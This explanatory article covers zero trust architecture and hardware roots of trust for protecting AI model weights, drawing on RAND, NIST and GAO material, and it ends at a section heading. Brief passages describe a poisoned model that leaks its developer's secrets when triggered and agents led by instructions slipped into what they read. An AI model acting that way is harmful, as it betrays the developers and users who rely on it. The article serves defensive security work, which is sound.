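# Zero trust security for AI systems and the role of hardware roots of trust

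## What are zero trust and hardware roots of trust, and what do they protect in an AI system?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that judges each access request on current evidence, rather than granting trust based on network location or ownership. A laptop on the company's network gets no more trust than one in a hotel lobby. A hardware root of trust is a component, fixed in a machine's silicon or protected by it, that must be assumed to behave correctly because nothing beneath it could detect its failure. Zero trust was developed by network architects, and hardware roots of trust by chip and firmware engineers. The two are used together when a machine requests access to something valuable, because the machine must then provide evidence about itself, and that evidence starts with the root of trust.

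An AI developer's main asset is often a set of files. An AI model consists mostly of its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training, and a large model's weights fill terabytes of ordinary storage. Anyone who copies those files has the model. The developer can revoke accounts and go to court, but it cannot recall the copy or find out how many others exist. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the source of much of the field's vocabulary. It noted that a leading model had already leaked beyond recall once, and perhaps twice, citing press accounts of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

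A thief also avoids most of the cost of developing the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while the computing to run such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Those figures are old, but the weights are worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than training one. The developer's restrictions also don't reliably survive the theft. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government report, notes that people with direct access to weights can remove safety features with far less effort than training a new model would take, and that outsiders may find such use difficult to monitor. None of this applies to weights that a developer publishes on purpose, since guarding particular copies of a public model achieves nothing.

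### Some basic terms

Training runs on *accelerators*, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that specialise in the bulk arithmetic that models need. A large run takes weeks or months, and the cluster saves the weights at intervals in case something fails. Each saved copy is a *checkpoint*, and one from late in the run may be worth nearly as much as the finished model. Accelerators, server boards and network cards carry *firmware*, software stored in the device's own memory chips. Some firmware starts before the operating system, which often cannot reliably inspect it.

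Most of the defences rest on a few cryptographic tools. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A *digital signature* ties a hash to a signer. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signer approved exactly this file. An *encryption key* is a secret number used to make data unreadable and to make it readable again. A thief can't use an encrypted checkpoint without the key, so the developer's problem becomes deciding which people and machines may have the key.

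### The assets along the pipeline

Model weights concentrate more value in one place than any other part of an AI system, but an attacker can target the training data well before the weights exist. Developers often scrape these data from public sources or buy them from aggregators, so a thief may gain little that was secret. Tampering is the larger worry, because an attacker who slips chosen examples into the data can plant behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its 2024 report, lists a version of this attack in which a poisoned model, once deployed, leaks its developer's secrets when triggered.

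The code holds much of the know-how. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who steals a training recipe therefore gets a head start on the next model, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. A recipe is also small enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which no file protection prevents. Attackers can also tamper with code, and a malicious change to a third-party software library runs with whatever permissions the training job has.

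On the training cluster, the weights sit in accelerator memory, normally in readable form because the chips have to do arithmetic on them. An intruder who controls a server's operating system or firmware may be able to read or alter them there. The checkpoint store is a simpler target because its files are static and a single successful copy yields the whole model. An intruder who can write to the store might instead replace a checkpoint with an altered one, and SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* warns that altered weights can make a system's output wrong or even dangerous. Developers also tend to overlook some of the copies they have. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate attack route, and the AI company Anthropic's design for protecting models while they answer queries explicitly excludes risks at other stages of a model's life, such as insecure backups.

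Inference servers, which run a finished model for users, have to keep the model's weights loaded while answering strangers over the internet. An attacker may look for a prompt that makes the server execute code. An attacker can also train an imitation of the model without stealing the weights, by collecting enough of its answers. An intruder who compromises the server can read what users type and change the answers they get back. When a customer runs the model on its own premises, the developer no longer controls the building or the staff.

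The last part to protect is the agent, a model that uses tools to open files, run code and call other services. An attacker who steals an agent's credentials gains access to whatever they unlock, and one who can slip instructions into the material the agent reads may get the same access without stealing anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that even without an attacker, an internal coding assistant with broad access to the codebase may show restricted material to unauthorised employees.

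### From the perimeter to zero trust

Companies long protected their assets with a perimeter. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, staff logged in at the edge, and machines inside the network largely accepted one another's connections. CU Times' *Trust No One* (2010) records the industry's motto that the network should be like an M&M, hard and crunchy outside, soft and chewy in the middle.

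A perimeter firewall cannot stop an attacker who is already inside the network from moving between machines. Suppose an employee opens a malicious attachment, giving an attacker control of an unimportant laptop. The attacker finds a saved password for a shared server on the laptop, then an administrator's open session on that server, and uses the administrator's rights to reach the checkpoint store. None of the steps from the laptop to the store crosses the firewall. Security engineers call this *lateral movement*. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the main US government guideline on zero trust, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies. Perimeter firewalls also don't protect remote staff and cloud services, which are outside the perimeter.

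Criticism of perimeter security predates the term "zero trust". The US Defense Department had already published a design, "black core", that secured individual transactions instead of the network's edge. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, took up the idea, calling it "de-perimeterisation". *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes the pressures behind it, including vulnerable network interiors and firewalls that were becoming hard to maintain as traffic grew in volume and variety. One of the Jericho Forum's "commandments" (2007) required every device to be capable of maintaining its security policy on an untrusted network. This is demanding because the device needs some way to protect its own integrity without help from the network.

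John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust" and introduced it as a model of information security in *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010). Dark Reading's *Forrester Pushes 'Zero Trust' Model For Security* reported that his central demand was to drop the distinction between a trusted internal network and an untrusted external one, and to inspect all traffic on both sides.

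Google started a programme named BeyondCorp in response to Operation Aurora, an attack in which intruders used targeted phishing to compromise trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies. In 2014, Ward and Beyer explained in *BeyondCorp* that Google was removing the need for a privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Access then depended on the user, the device and the device's current state, which made it important to know how reliable the evidence about that state was.

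The standard definition of zero trust comes from NIST's August 2020 guideline. Rose and colleagues define it as a collection of concepts that aim to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as already compromised. *Least privilege* means that a requester gets only the rights the task needs. Permission to use one resource doesn't grant permission to use another, and even a company-owned device must show that it is in a secure state.

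Rose and colleagues illustrate the remaining weakness with an airport. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then move around the boarding area, where everyone is treated as screened. That area is an *implicit trust zone*, the space behind an enforcement point where everything is trusted without further checks. Zero trust shrinks each zone by moving the security checkpoints closer to the gates. In an AI company, this could mean that engineers already logged in to the research cluster must pass a separate check to access stored model checkpoints.

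Zero trust rests on a rule that practitioners call *assume breach*, which means designing a network as though an attacker is already inside, whether or not one is. Staff authenticate every connection, encrypt internal traffic, and judge a design by how much an intruder gains from any single stolen password or infected machine. They expect that a laptop will sometimes be compromised, so they treat any path from that laptop to the model weights as a design fault.

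The guideline describes its tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully achieve, and says most organisations will probably run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences. The tenets also exclude anonymous public users, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on them. This exclusion matters to AI developers because a public chatbot has to accept input from people the company may know very little about.

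### Where the checking stops

Zero trust is impossible in the literal sense, because the policy engine, which grants or refuses access, has to rely on the system that authenticates users, the software that reports a laptop's condition, and its own code. Rose and colleagues acknowledge this and write about reducing uncertainties because nobody can eliminate them.

A machine's report about its own condition is especially hard to trust. Suppose a server must show that it runs approved software before it receives the key to a checkpoint. A program on the server can hash the installed software and send the result. But if an intruder has altered the operating system, it can feed that program false data, and the hash will match the approved software's. The developer can move the check down to the small program that loads the operating system, and then to the firmware, but the same problem recurs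 at each step because a layer can check the one above it but can't reliably check itself.

The regress has to end in something an intruder cannot rewrite, called the root of trust. This is typically a small amount of code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in a chip, together with a secret key that the chip protects. The root begins a *chain of trust* by checking the first piece of firmware before that firmware runs. The firmware then checks the loader, and the loader checks the operating system. NIST's separate guideline on firmware, SP 800-193, builds on such roots.

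Zero trust and roots of trust conflict less than their names suggest. Zero trust removes the trust that people grant a machine by default because it is in the right building or carries the company's asset tag. Some trust remains in the *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The aim is to make that base small and open to examination. Specialists can review several thousand lines of start-up code line by line, which nobody can do for an operating system with tens of millions of lines. If the manufacturer publishes the start-up code, outsiders can repeat the review.

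A flaw in a hardware root of trust undermines every check that relies on it, and the chip's owner often cannot repair what was fixed in silicon at the factory. The owner must also trust the companies that designed and made the chip. RAND's list of attack routes includes both breaching hardware security and compromising equipment that an organisation buys.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

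How much of this a developer needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's May 2024 report gave AI companies and governments a common way to discuss that. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. They compiled 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. The experts rated how feasible each vector would be against an average technology company for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). RAND then matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, and a benchmark list of defences that adds to those of the levels below.

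The table lists the attacker classes alongside the parts of each benchmark that concern zero trust and hardware. "Maturity" refers to the four stages in a zero trust model from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Level | Zero trust and hardware measures at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | "Traditional" maturity; devices with a root of trust |
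| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | "Initial" maturity; weight-encryption keys in a key management system |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3 | "Advanced" maturity; dedicated devices for weights |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 | "Optimal" maturity; confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
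| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | SL5 | Completely isolated weight storage; formal verification of key hardware |

Zero trust and a root of trust both appear at the bottom of RAND's scale, so RAND treats them as foundations for later measures. Hardware matters more at SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. RAND is also more cautious in describing the top level. It says systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but only that someone could plausibly claim this of an SL5 system.

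RAND also named eight urgent priorities. Developers should write a security plan focused on weight theft, keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the interfaces through which staff and software use the model. They should also run programmes against insider threats, build several layers of defence, and hire outside teams to simulate realistic attacks. The eighth priority is *confidential computing*, which means processing data inside a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's administrator cannot read, after the hardware has reported what it is running. RAND called it harder than the rest and, in mid-2024, not yet ready for production, though the experts strongly agreed on its importance. Only this priority depends directly on a hardware root of trust. The others are largely matters of organisation and ordinary engineering. Strength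 in one area does not make up for a gap in another; attested hardware, for example, will not stop an authorised employee from taking a bribe.

The scale is a structured summary of expert opinion, not the result of controlled tests. RAND describes each feasibility score as a rough centre of the views it heard. Experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but differed widely about states, whose operations mostly stay secret. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nonetheless reuse the attacker classes unchanged in their scale for protecting algorithmic know-how. They rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from that scale.

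RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and it saw no feasible way to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. It estimated that the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy, probably with help from the national security community. The later SL5 Standard covers this top level in detail.

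## How does a zero trust system decide whether to grant a request?

A zero trust system decides whether to grant a request by comparing evidence about the requester with a policy for the resource. For example, when a crashed training job must read its last checkpoint to resume, a separate service first checks which program sent the request, which machine it runs on, that machine's condition, and whether the request fits the program's usual pattern. Rose and colleagues give seven tenets for such a system and describe the components that implement them.

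### The seven tenets

The first two tenets define what the system covers. Under the first, an organisation treats all its data sources and computing services as resources, and it may include employees' own devices if they can reach company systems. An AI developer would therefore need access rules for its evaluation servers and job scheduler as well as for its checkpoint store. The second tenet requires every connection, regardless of network location, to keep its contents secret, reveal tampering and authenticate its source.

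The third, fourth and sixth tenets govern how access is granted. They depend on the difference between *authentication*, which establishes who or what is asking, and *authorisation*, which establishes what the requester may do. The third tenet limits each grant to one session with one resource, with the least privileges that the task needs. Rose and colleagues allow the system to have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently" rather than immediately before the transaction. The fourth makes the policy dynamic, so a rule can refer to the software on the requesting machine, the time of day, past behaviour or reports of an attack in progress. The sixth requires checks to continue after access is granted. The system may ask a user to authenticate again after a fixed time, when the user requests something new, or when activity looks abnormal.

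The fifth tenet is that the organisation should monitor the integrity and security of every device it owns or allows to connect. It may refuse all connections from a device with known vulnerabilities. The seventh is that it should collect as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and use this to improve its policies. Some of that traffic will contain private information about staff, so the organisation may have to inform them or obtain their consent.

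### The path of one request

NIST divides the work among three components. The *policy engine* decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. The *policy administrator* carries out the decision by setting up or shutting down the connection. The *policy enforcement point* sits between the requester and the resource, where it opens, watches and closes the connection. In one common arrangement, the enforcement point has two halves, a software agent on the requester's machine and a gateway directly in front of the resource. An engineer's request to open the checkpoint store would then proceed as follows:

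1. The agent on the engineer's laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator.
2. The policy administrator passes it to the policy engine, which evaluates it and logs the decision.
3. If the policy engine approves, the policy administrator sends the agent and the gateway what they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key.
4. The agent and the gateway connect, and encrypted data starts to flow.
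5. The policy administrator ends the connection when the work is finished, or earlier if the session times out, the engineer fails to reauthenticate or a security alert arrives.

The messages that set up the connection travel on the *control plane*, and the checkpoint travels on the *data plane*. Rose and colleagues require the two planes to be at least logically separate. Ordinary machines cannot directly reach the network that the policy components use to communicate, and only the enforcement points handle messages from both planes. Without this separation, an intruder on a compromised server could try to send the gateway a forged approval. The data path also doesn't exist until the policy administrator creates it, so an intruder who scans the network may not discover the store.

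Where the enforcement point sits determines the size of the implicit trust zone, the boarding area in NIST's airport comparison. A gateway that protects only the checkpoint store leaves a small zone. Some older systems cannot work with their own gateway, so an organisation may put a single gateway at the edge of a data centre. Everything inside then shares one level of trust, and users may be able to see resources they have no right to open. A third option is a web portal that needs no agent on the user's device. This suits outside collaborators, but the organisation learns less about their devices, and only while they are connected.

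The system also verifies the resource being requested. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes a reference design in which the system authenticates the machine hosting a resource and checks the machine's health before anyone can use the resource, then repeats both checks for as long as the machine is online. For a training job, this guards against an impostor store that supplies an altered checkpoint.

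### The trust algorithm

The policy engine reaches its decision through what NIST calls a *trust algorithm*. This takes five kinds of input:

- the request itself, which names the resource and may include the requester's software version
- a database of users and programs, with their privileges
- a database of devices and their known condition, for comparison with what the system can observe
- the minimum requirements for the resource, such as a second authentication factor
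- threat intelligence, usually from an outside service, about current attacks and malicious software.

A *criteria-based* algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. A *score-based* algorithm gives each source of evidence a value, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. It grants access if the total exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it may refuse the request or grant limited access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. Scores adapt to changing conditions more quickly than rules that an administrator edits by hand. They also let strong evidence of one kind make up for weak evidence of another, which helps a legitimate user whose laptop has missed an update but also helps an attacker who has stolen a valid password.

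Trust algorithms also differ in their use of history. A *singular* algorithm evaluates each request on its own. It is fast, but it can miss an attack that stays within the account's normal permissions. A *contextual* algorithm also takes recent behaviour into account. In NIST's example, it raises an alert when a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day opens more than 100. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them. These algorithms are less well suited to detecting the theft of model weights, though, because a thief may need only one request to copy a checkpoint, and a legitimate job reads just as much data when it restarts.

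Someone has to choose the conditions, weights and thresholds for each resource. Rose and colleagues expect a tuning phase in which the system refuses some legitimate requests because it is misconfigured. How long this phase lasts depends partly on how many wrong refusals and wrong approvals the organisation will tolerate.

### Requests from programs

Most requests in an AI cluster come from programs rather than people. Training jobs read data and write checkpoints, evaluation services load those checkpoints, and schedulers start and stop all of them. Network addresses identify programs poorly, because operators move programs between machines and intermediate devices can hide where a call came from. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) extends NIST's guideline to this setting by giving each program a *workload identity*,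 a short-lived cryptographic credential of its own.

Chandramouli and Butcher give the example of SPIFFE, a standard that names each program with a string resembling a web address. Each program carries its name in a document that others can verify, usually a certificate like those websites use. When one program calls another, each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Ideally, Chandramouli and Butcher would have programs repeat this for every request, but that would slow applications down too much. Programs therefore authenticate when they open a connection, and the system keeps connections short, sometimes only 15 to 30 minutes.

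Chandramouli and Butcher recommend five checks while an application is running. The system should encrypt connections between programs, authenticate each program, and confirm that the calling program is allowed to use the one it calls. It should also authenticate the human user behind the call and confirm that this user is allowed to act on the particular resource. For instance, an evaluation service might have permission to read checkpoints in general, while the engineer who started it is not allowed to access the newest model. The request carries the user's identity in a signed token, which each program that handles the request verifies.

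Rules based on identity can also be more exact. A traditional firewall rule allows one range of network addresses to reach another on a certain port. Chandramouli and Butcher give an example in which Service 1 may call Service 2 on one port, using only GET, the web's read command, and only for paths under "/public". A similar rule in an AI cluster could let an evaluation job read one model's checkpoints but not overwrite them. Engineers can see what such a rule permits by reading it, which makes mistakes easier to catch. The rule also still works when a program moves to another cloud.

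A *sidecar proxy*, a small program that runs beside each service and intercepts all its traffic, usually enforces these rules. The proxy is separate from the service's own code, so the check doesn't depend on programmers remembering to include it. Chandramouli and Butcher still keep network rules as a second layer, partly because existing regulations require them.

Organisations often don't know which calls between their programs are legitimate. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest recording the calls that programs make today and writing rules from that record. This is practical, but if an intruder is active during the recording, the rules may permit the intruder's traffic.

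A workload identity does not show that the machine running the workload is free of compromise. An intruder who controls the server's operating system may be able to use a program's private key while the program is running. Because the certificate expires quickly, a stolen copy is useful only briefly, but an intruder who still controls the server could also steal its replacement.

### An example with invented numbers

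Suppose a policy engine scores requests to read a checkpoint on four kinds of evidence, each between 0 and 1. Identity has a weight of 0.4, device state 0.3, behaviour 0.2 and context, such as time and location, 0.1. The threshold is 0.8. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. The score is:

0.4 × identity + 0.3 × device state + 0.2 × behaviour + 0.1 × context

| Request | Identity | Device state | Behaviour | Context | Score | Decision |
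|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest job on an approved server | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.98 | Granted |
| Thief with stolen credentials on an unapproved machine | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | Refused |
| The same thief, with a false report of device state | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | Granted |

A thief who uses stolen credentials on an unapproved machine gets the full score for identity but none of the 0.3 points for device state. Without those points, a request can score at most 0.7, which is too low for the policy engine to grant it. But if the policy engine relies on software on the machine to report its state, a thief who controls that software can send a false report, gain the missing 0.3 points and get in.

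Changing the threshold or the weights doesn't help much. With the false report in place, the thief's behaviour score could fall to 0.1 and the total would still be 0.82. A threshold of 0.95 would keep this thief out, but it would also refuse an honest job whose behaviour scored 0.7, perhaps because an engineer restarted it at an unusual hour. A criteria-based algorithm that requires an approved machine doesn't solve the problem either, because the false report meets that requirement. The developer could put more weight on behaviour, but a patient thief can imitate a normal job.

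The evidence about the device therefore has to start from a hardware root of trust, which can support it through *remote attestation*, a signed report of the machine's hardware and the software it is running.

### The weaknesses that NIST identifies

Rose and colleagues list several threats to zero trust systems, beginning with the decision process. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules could make an unapproved change or a damaging mistake, and a compromised policy administrator component could connect a requester whom the rules would exclude. NIST recommends configuring and monitoring both components properly, logging every change to them and making the changes subject to audit. Logging and auditing help investigators afterwards and may deter insiders, but they protect model weights less well, because an auditor may find the change only after someone has copied the weights.

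The system can also fail by becoming unavailable. Resources cannot connect to one another without the policy administrator, so an attacker who floods it with traffic can halt the organisation's work, and a cloud provider could halt it by accident. NIST suggests hosting policy enforcement in a well-secured cloud or replicating it in several places, but acknowledges that this only reduces the risk. Short-lived connections between programs increase the dependence on the policy administrator. For example, a training run that lasts months may have to renew its credentials thousands of times.

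Stolen credentials and malicious insiders remain a threat because a valid account still gives access to everything its owner may use. Zero trust prevents whoever is using the account from reaching other resources. A second authentication factor makes theft harder, and a contextual algorithm may detect unusual use. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to respond by targeting the accounts with the most valuable permissions. Attackers could identify those accounts from the policy database, so NIST wants it to have the most restrictive access rules. For an AI developer, this strengthens the case for letting very few people or programs read whole checkpoints.

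NIST's guideline also considers software agents that administer the zero trust system in place of a human. In 2020, Rose and colleagues described how such agents should authenticate themselves as an open issue. An agent might mistake an attack for normal activity, or the reverse, and NIST recommends regular retuning to reduce these errors. An attacker might also trick an agent into granting access or steal its credentials, which may be only a secret key, whereas a human administrator would also need a second factor. The guideline offers no comparable remedy for trickery, which has become a bigger problem as AI agents have taken on more work.

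Another threat is that an organisation may be unable to inspect much of the traffic on its network because it is encrypted. The organisation must then look for suspicious patterns in the source, destination and timing of connections. Proprietary data formats can also tie an organisation to one supplier, so NIST advises weighing the cost of switching before choosing a supplier.

### What deployment has shown

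Borchert and colleagues published the final report on the most detailed public trial in June 2025. NIST worked with 24 technology companies to build 19 zero trust systems in a laboratory from commercial products. The team began with identity management tools, added cloud resources, and later divided the networks into smaller protected segments. It also tested the controls with software that imitates attackers.

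The trial showed that organisations can assemble much of NIST's design from existing products, but the products often work poorly together. Two of the first systems checked the user and the requesting device, but did not authenticate the machine hosting the resource or check its health. Another could not calculate trust scores because none of the participating companies supplied a compatible product. A large system may have several policy engines, and these typically did not share information. One engine might record that a laptop breaks the security rules and another that its user is behaving suspiciously, but neither could combine the two records. In one system, Forescout's software could receive reports of non-compliant devices from Microsoft's device manager, Intune, but could not send its own findings back.

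The team's test scenarios included stolen credentials, requests between programs and connections from devices already under suspicion. The team tried none of these on the first three systems, but all the scenarios were in scope for the last thirteen. No scenario involved a machine that falsifies its own health report, which is how the thief in the hypothetical example got in.

The US government also requires its own agencies to adopt zero trust. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) examined the plans of 22 civilian agencies. By August 2026, five had fully addressed the selected guidance from NIST and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Officials at the other 17 cited limited staffing and funding, among other reasons. Several of the 40 recommendations concern basic steps. For example, the departments of Agriculture, Education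 and Energy still had to finish identifying the actors in their computing environments. A policy engine cannot properly judge requests from actors that the organisation has not identified.

In *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, Bracken (2026) lists the five as the Departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration. The audit assessed plans, not whether the systems stop intruders, so the headline overstates its findings. Bracken also reports that 13 agencies had documented how mature zero trust was on all their most important systems, six had done so partly and three had not done so at all.

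The US Department of Defense has a firmer deadline, aiming to reach a baseline it calls "target level" before fiscal year 2027 ends in September 2027. According to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*, this means meeting 91 outcomes for ordinary computer systems, with 61 more advanced ones due by fiscal 2032. The department planned to release a second version of its strategy around March 2026, extending zero trust to weapons and industrial equipment. Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025) described officials preparing, two years before the deadline, to review dozens of detailed plans from defence organisations. Those plans and targets show what the department intends to install, but they are not evidence that it will meet the deadline.

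Good data on whether zero trust reduces breaches are lacking. Borchert and colleagues call the approach effective against internal and external threats, but their demonstrations tested whether products enforced a policy in a laboratory. GAO warns that agencies with incomplete plans face a higher risk of attack, but bases this on gaps in the plans, not a count of incidents. In 2020, Rose and colleagues listed attackers' response to zero trust among the gaps in knowledge. A simple comparison of breach rates would not settle the question, because organisations that adopt zero trust may also spend more on other defences and may detect more breaches through better monitoring. It would be more informative to give skilled testers the same stolen account in similar networks, with and without zero trust controls, and record how far they get.

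## How does a hardware root of trust keep a server's firmware intact?

A hardware root of trust keeps a server's firmware intact by checking it before it runs, rejecting changes that the manufacturer has not signed, and starting a repair when a check fails. The server's reports about its own condition are only as reliable as these protections. Many designs provide only some of them, and none can detect mistakes in correctly signed firmware.

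### Why firmware matters in an AI server

A server contains many small computers besides its main processor. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft of NIST SP 800-193, notes that a system may have tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with their own firmware. Even some power supplies and fans have one. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) explains that firmware sits in memory that keeps its contents without power. Wiping the disks and reinstalling the operating system therefore leaves the firmware, and any malware in it, unchanged. Owners may also rarely or never update a device's firmware, so a known flaw can go unfixed for years.

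The main processor's boot firmware prepares the hardware and then hands control to the operating system. An intruder who changes this firmware can tamper with the operating system as it loads. Some of the firmware keeps running afterwards, with more privileges than the operating system.

The *baseboard management controller* (BMC) is a separate computer on the server's main board. Administrators use it to remotely reconfigure the server, monitor its hardware and install firmware, even when the server is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that a compromised BMC can give an intruder lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet of machines.

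The network card handles data entering and leaving the server, and Regenscheid warns that an attacker could alter its firmware to copy data out or intercept traffic between two machines. His draft describes the GPU chiefly as the part that drives a screen, which suited most computers in 2017. In an AI server, GPU firmware deserves more attention because the GPU's memory holds the model's weights.

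The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) is a US government programme that sets security requirements for commercial products. Its *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) lists an attacker gaining a permanent presence in firmware among the threats a product must address. For servers, the profile expressly includes any baseboard management controller (BMC) that updates the platform's firmware.

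### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's first firmware guideline, in 2011, covered only boot firmware. SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), extended the scope to all the firmware in a machine, according to TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2021). Its stated purpose is to resist destructive attacks, which can leave a machine unable to start until its manufacturer reprograms it. The final version, published in May 2018, keeps the draft's three principles: protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover from them.

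Each principle relies on its own root of trust. The draft requires manufacturers to make each root unchangeable or protect its integrity.

The *root of trust for update* protects firmware by checking the signature on any new version before the update completes. It contains the signature-checking code and a key store, which holds the manufacturer's public key or a hash of it. Regenscheid's draft requires a signature scheme with at least 112 bits of strength, meaning that the best known attack would take at least about 2^112 operations. The device must also block every other way of writing to the firmware's memory. Software running under the operating system must not be able to interfere with these protections, even if an intruder has full administrator rights.

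The one exception is that a person at the machine may install unsigned firmware if the device can confirm that someone is physically present, for instance through a button or a jumper on the board. A remote console doesn't count, because malware could imitate the person using it. The exception lets technicians repair a broken server, but a dishonest technician could also abuse it, so the data centre needs physical security as well.

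A server's settings, such as which disk to start from, are harder to protect than its code because the operating system has legitimate reasons to change some of them. The draft requires devices to reject malformed settings and to accept changes only with an administrator's authority. But Regenscheid acknowledges that malicious software may still be able to make a well-formed but wrong change through the normal interfaces.

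A signature also doesn't show that the owner wants an update. Regenscheid calls an update *authentic* if the device can verify its source and that nobody has altered it. An update is *authorised* if someone with the right to permit it has done so. The manufacturer usually provides the assurance that an update is authentic, and the owner usually authorises it. For example, a network card's manufacturer might release an authentic update during a training run, and the cluster's operator might refuse to install it until the run ends.

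An attacker can exploit the difference through *rollback*, installing an older version of the firmware that may have a well-known flaw but still has a valid signature. The draft requires the update mechanism to be able to prevent unauthorised rollback to a version with a known weakness, which devices can do by comparing version numbers. Because a new version can malfunction, a device may still permit rollback under extra conditions, such as someone being physically present.

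Protection can fail, and some devices cannot support it fully. The *root of trust for detection* checks a device's firmware against a signature or a stored hash before the firmware runs. An attack that corrupts the firmware must not also corrupt this root or the information it uses for comparison. If the check fails, the device must be able to start a recovery. The draft recommends, but does not require, that the device also log the event and notify someone. An AI developer should probably require the notification, since a failed check may be the first sign that an intruder has reached the cluster.

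The *root of trust for recovery* obtains an authentic copy of the firmware, either from protected storage on the machine or over the network, and installs it. The copy needs its own protection so that whatever damaged the running firmware doesn't damage the backup too. Recovery also raises some practical problems:

- Restoring the version that the attacker exploited may start a cycle of attack and recovery.
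- Overwriting the damaged firmware may destroy evidence, so Regenscheid advises keeping a copy of it where practical.
- Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits many machines, but some owners prefer an administrator to investigate first.
- An attacker may have changed the recovery policy itself, so a device must not rely on its own stored policies to repair its settings.

Chip manufacturers supply parts of this scheme under their own product names. *Signed Recovery*, a page for firmware developers, lists Intel's BIOS Guard and signed updates under protection, and Intel's Boot Guard under detection. Separate code handles recovery and checks the replacement firmware's signature.

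### Devices that depend on one another

Many components are too simple to check their own firmware. The guideline calls such a component a *symbiont device* and the one that helps it a *host device*. For example, a BMC might check and restore the firmware of a simpler controller on the same board. The host must meet the requirements for any function it provides, and the two devices need a secure channel between them. Otherwise an attacker could gain control of the symbiont's firmware by compromising or impersonating the host.

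A server's main processor can start correctly while a storage controller runs altered firmware from its own memory, so the server may need several chains of trust. A device that only passes updates along needs no special trust, though, because each recipient checks the signature itself.

The guideline gives a machine one of three ratings, based on its critical devices. These are the devices needed to get the machine running again and restore its full function. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* (2023), a firmware manufacturer's summary of the final guideline, defines the ratings in the same way as the draft:

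| Rating | What every critical device must have | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Roots of trust and protection | Full recovery |
| Recoverable | Roots of trust, detection and recovery | Full protection |
| Resilient | Roots of trust, protection, detection and recovery | None of the three |

A buyer should ask which devices the manufacturer counted as critical. A rating that covers the main processor and the BMC but leaves out the GPUs would be of limited use to an AI developer. The ratings also cover only whether firmware is intact, so a Resilient server may still run authentic firmware that can read the weights.

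### Verified boot and measured boot

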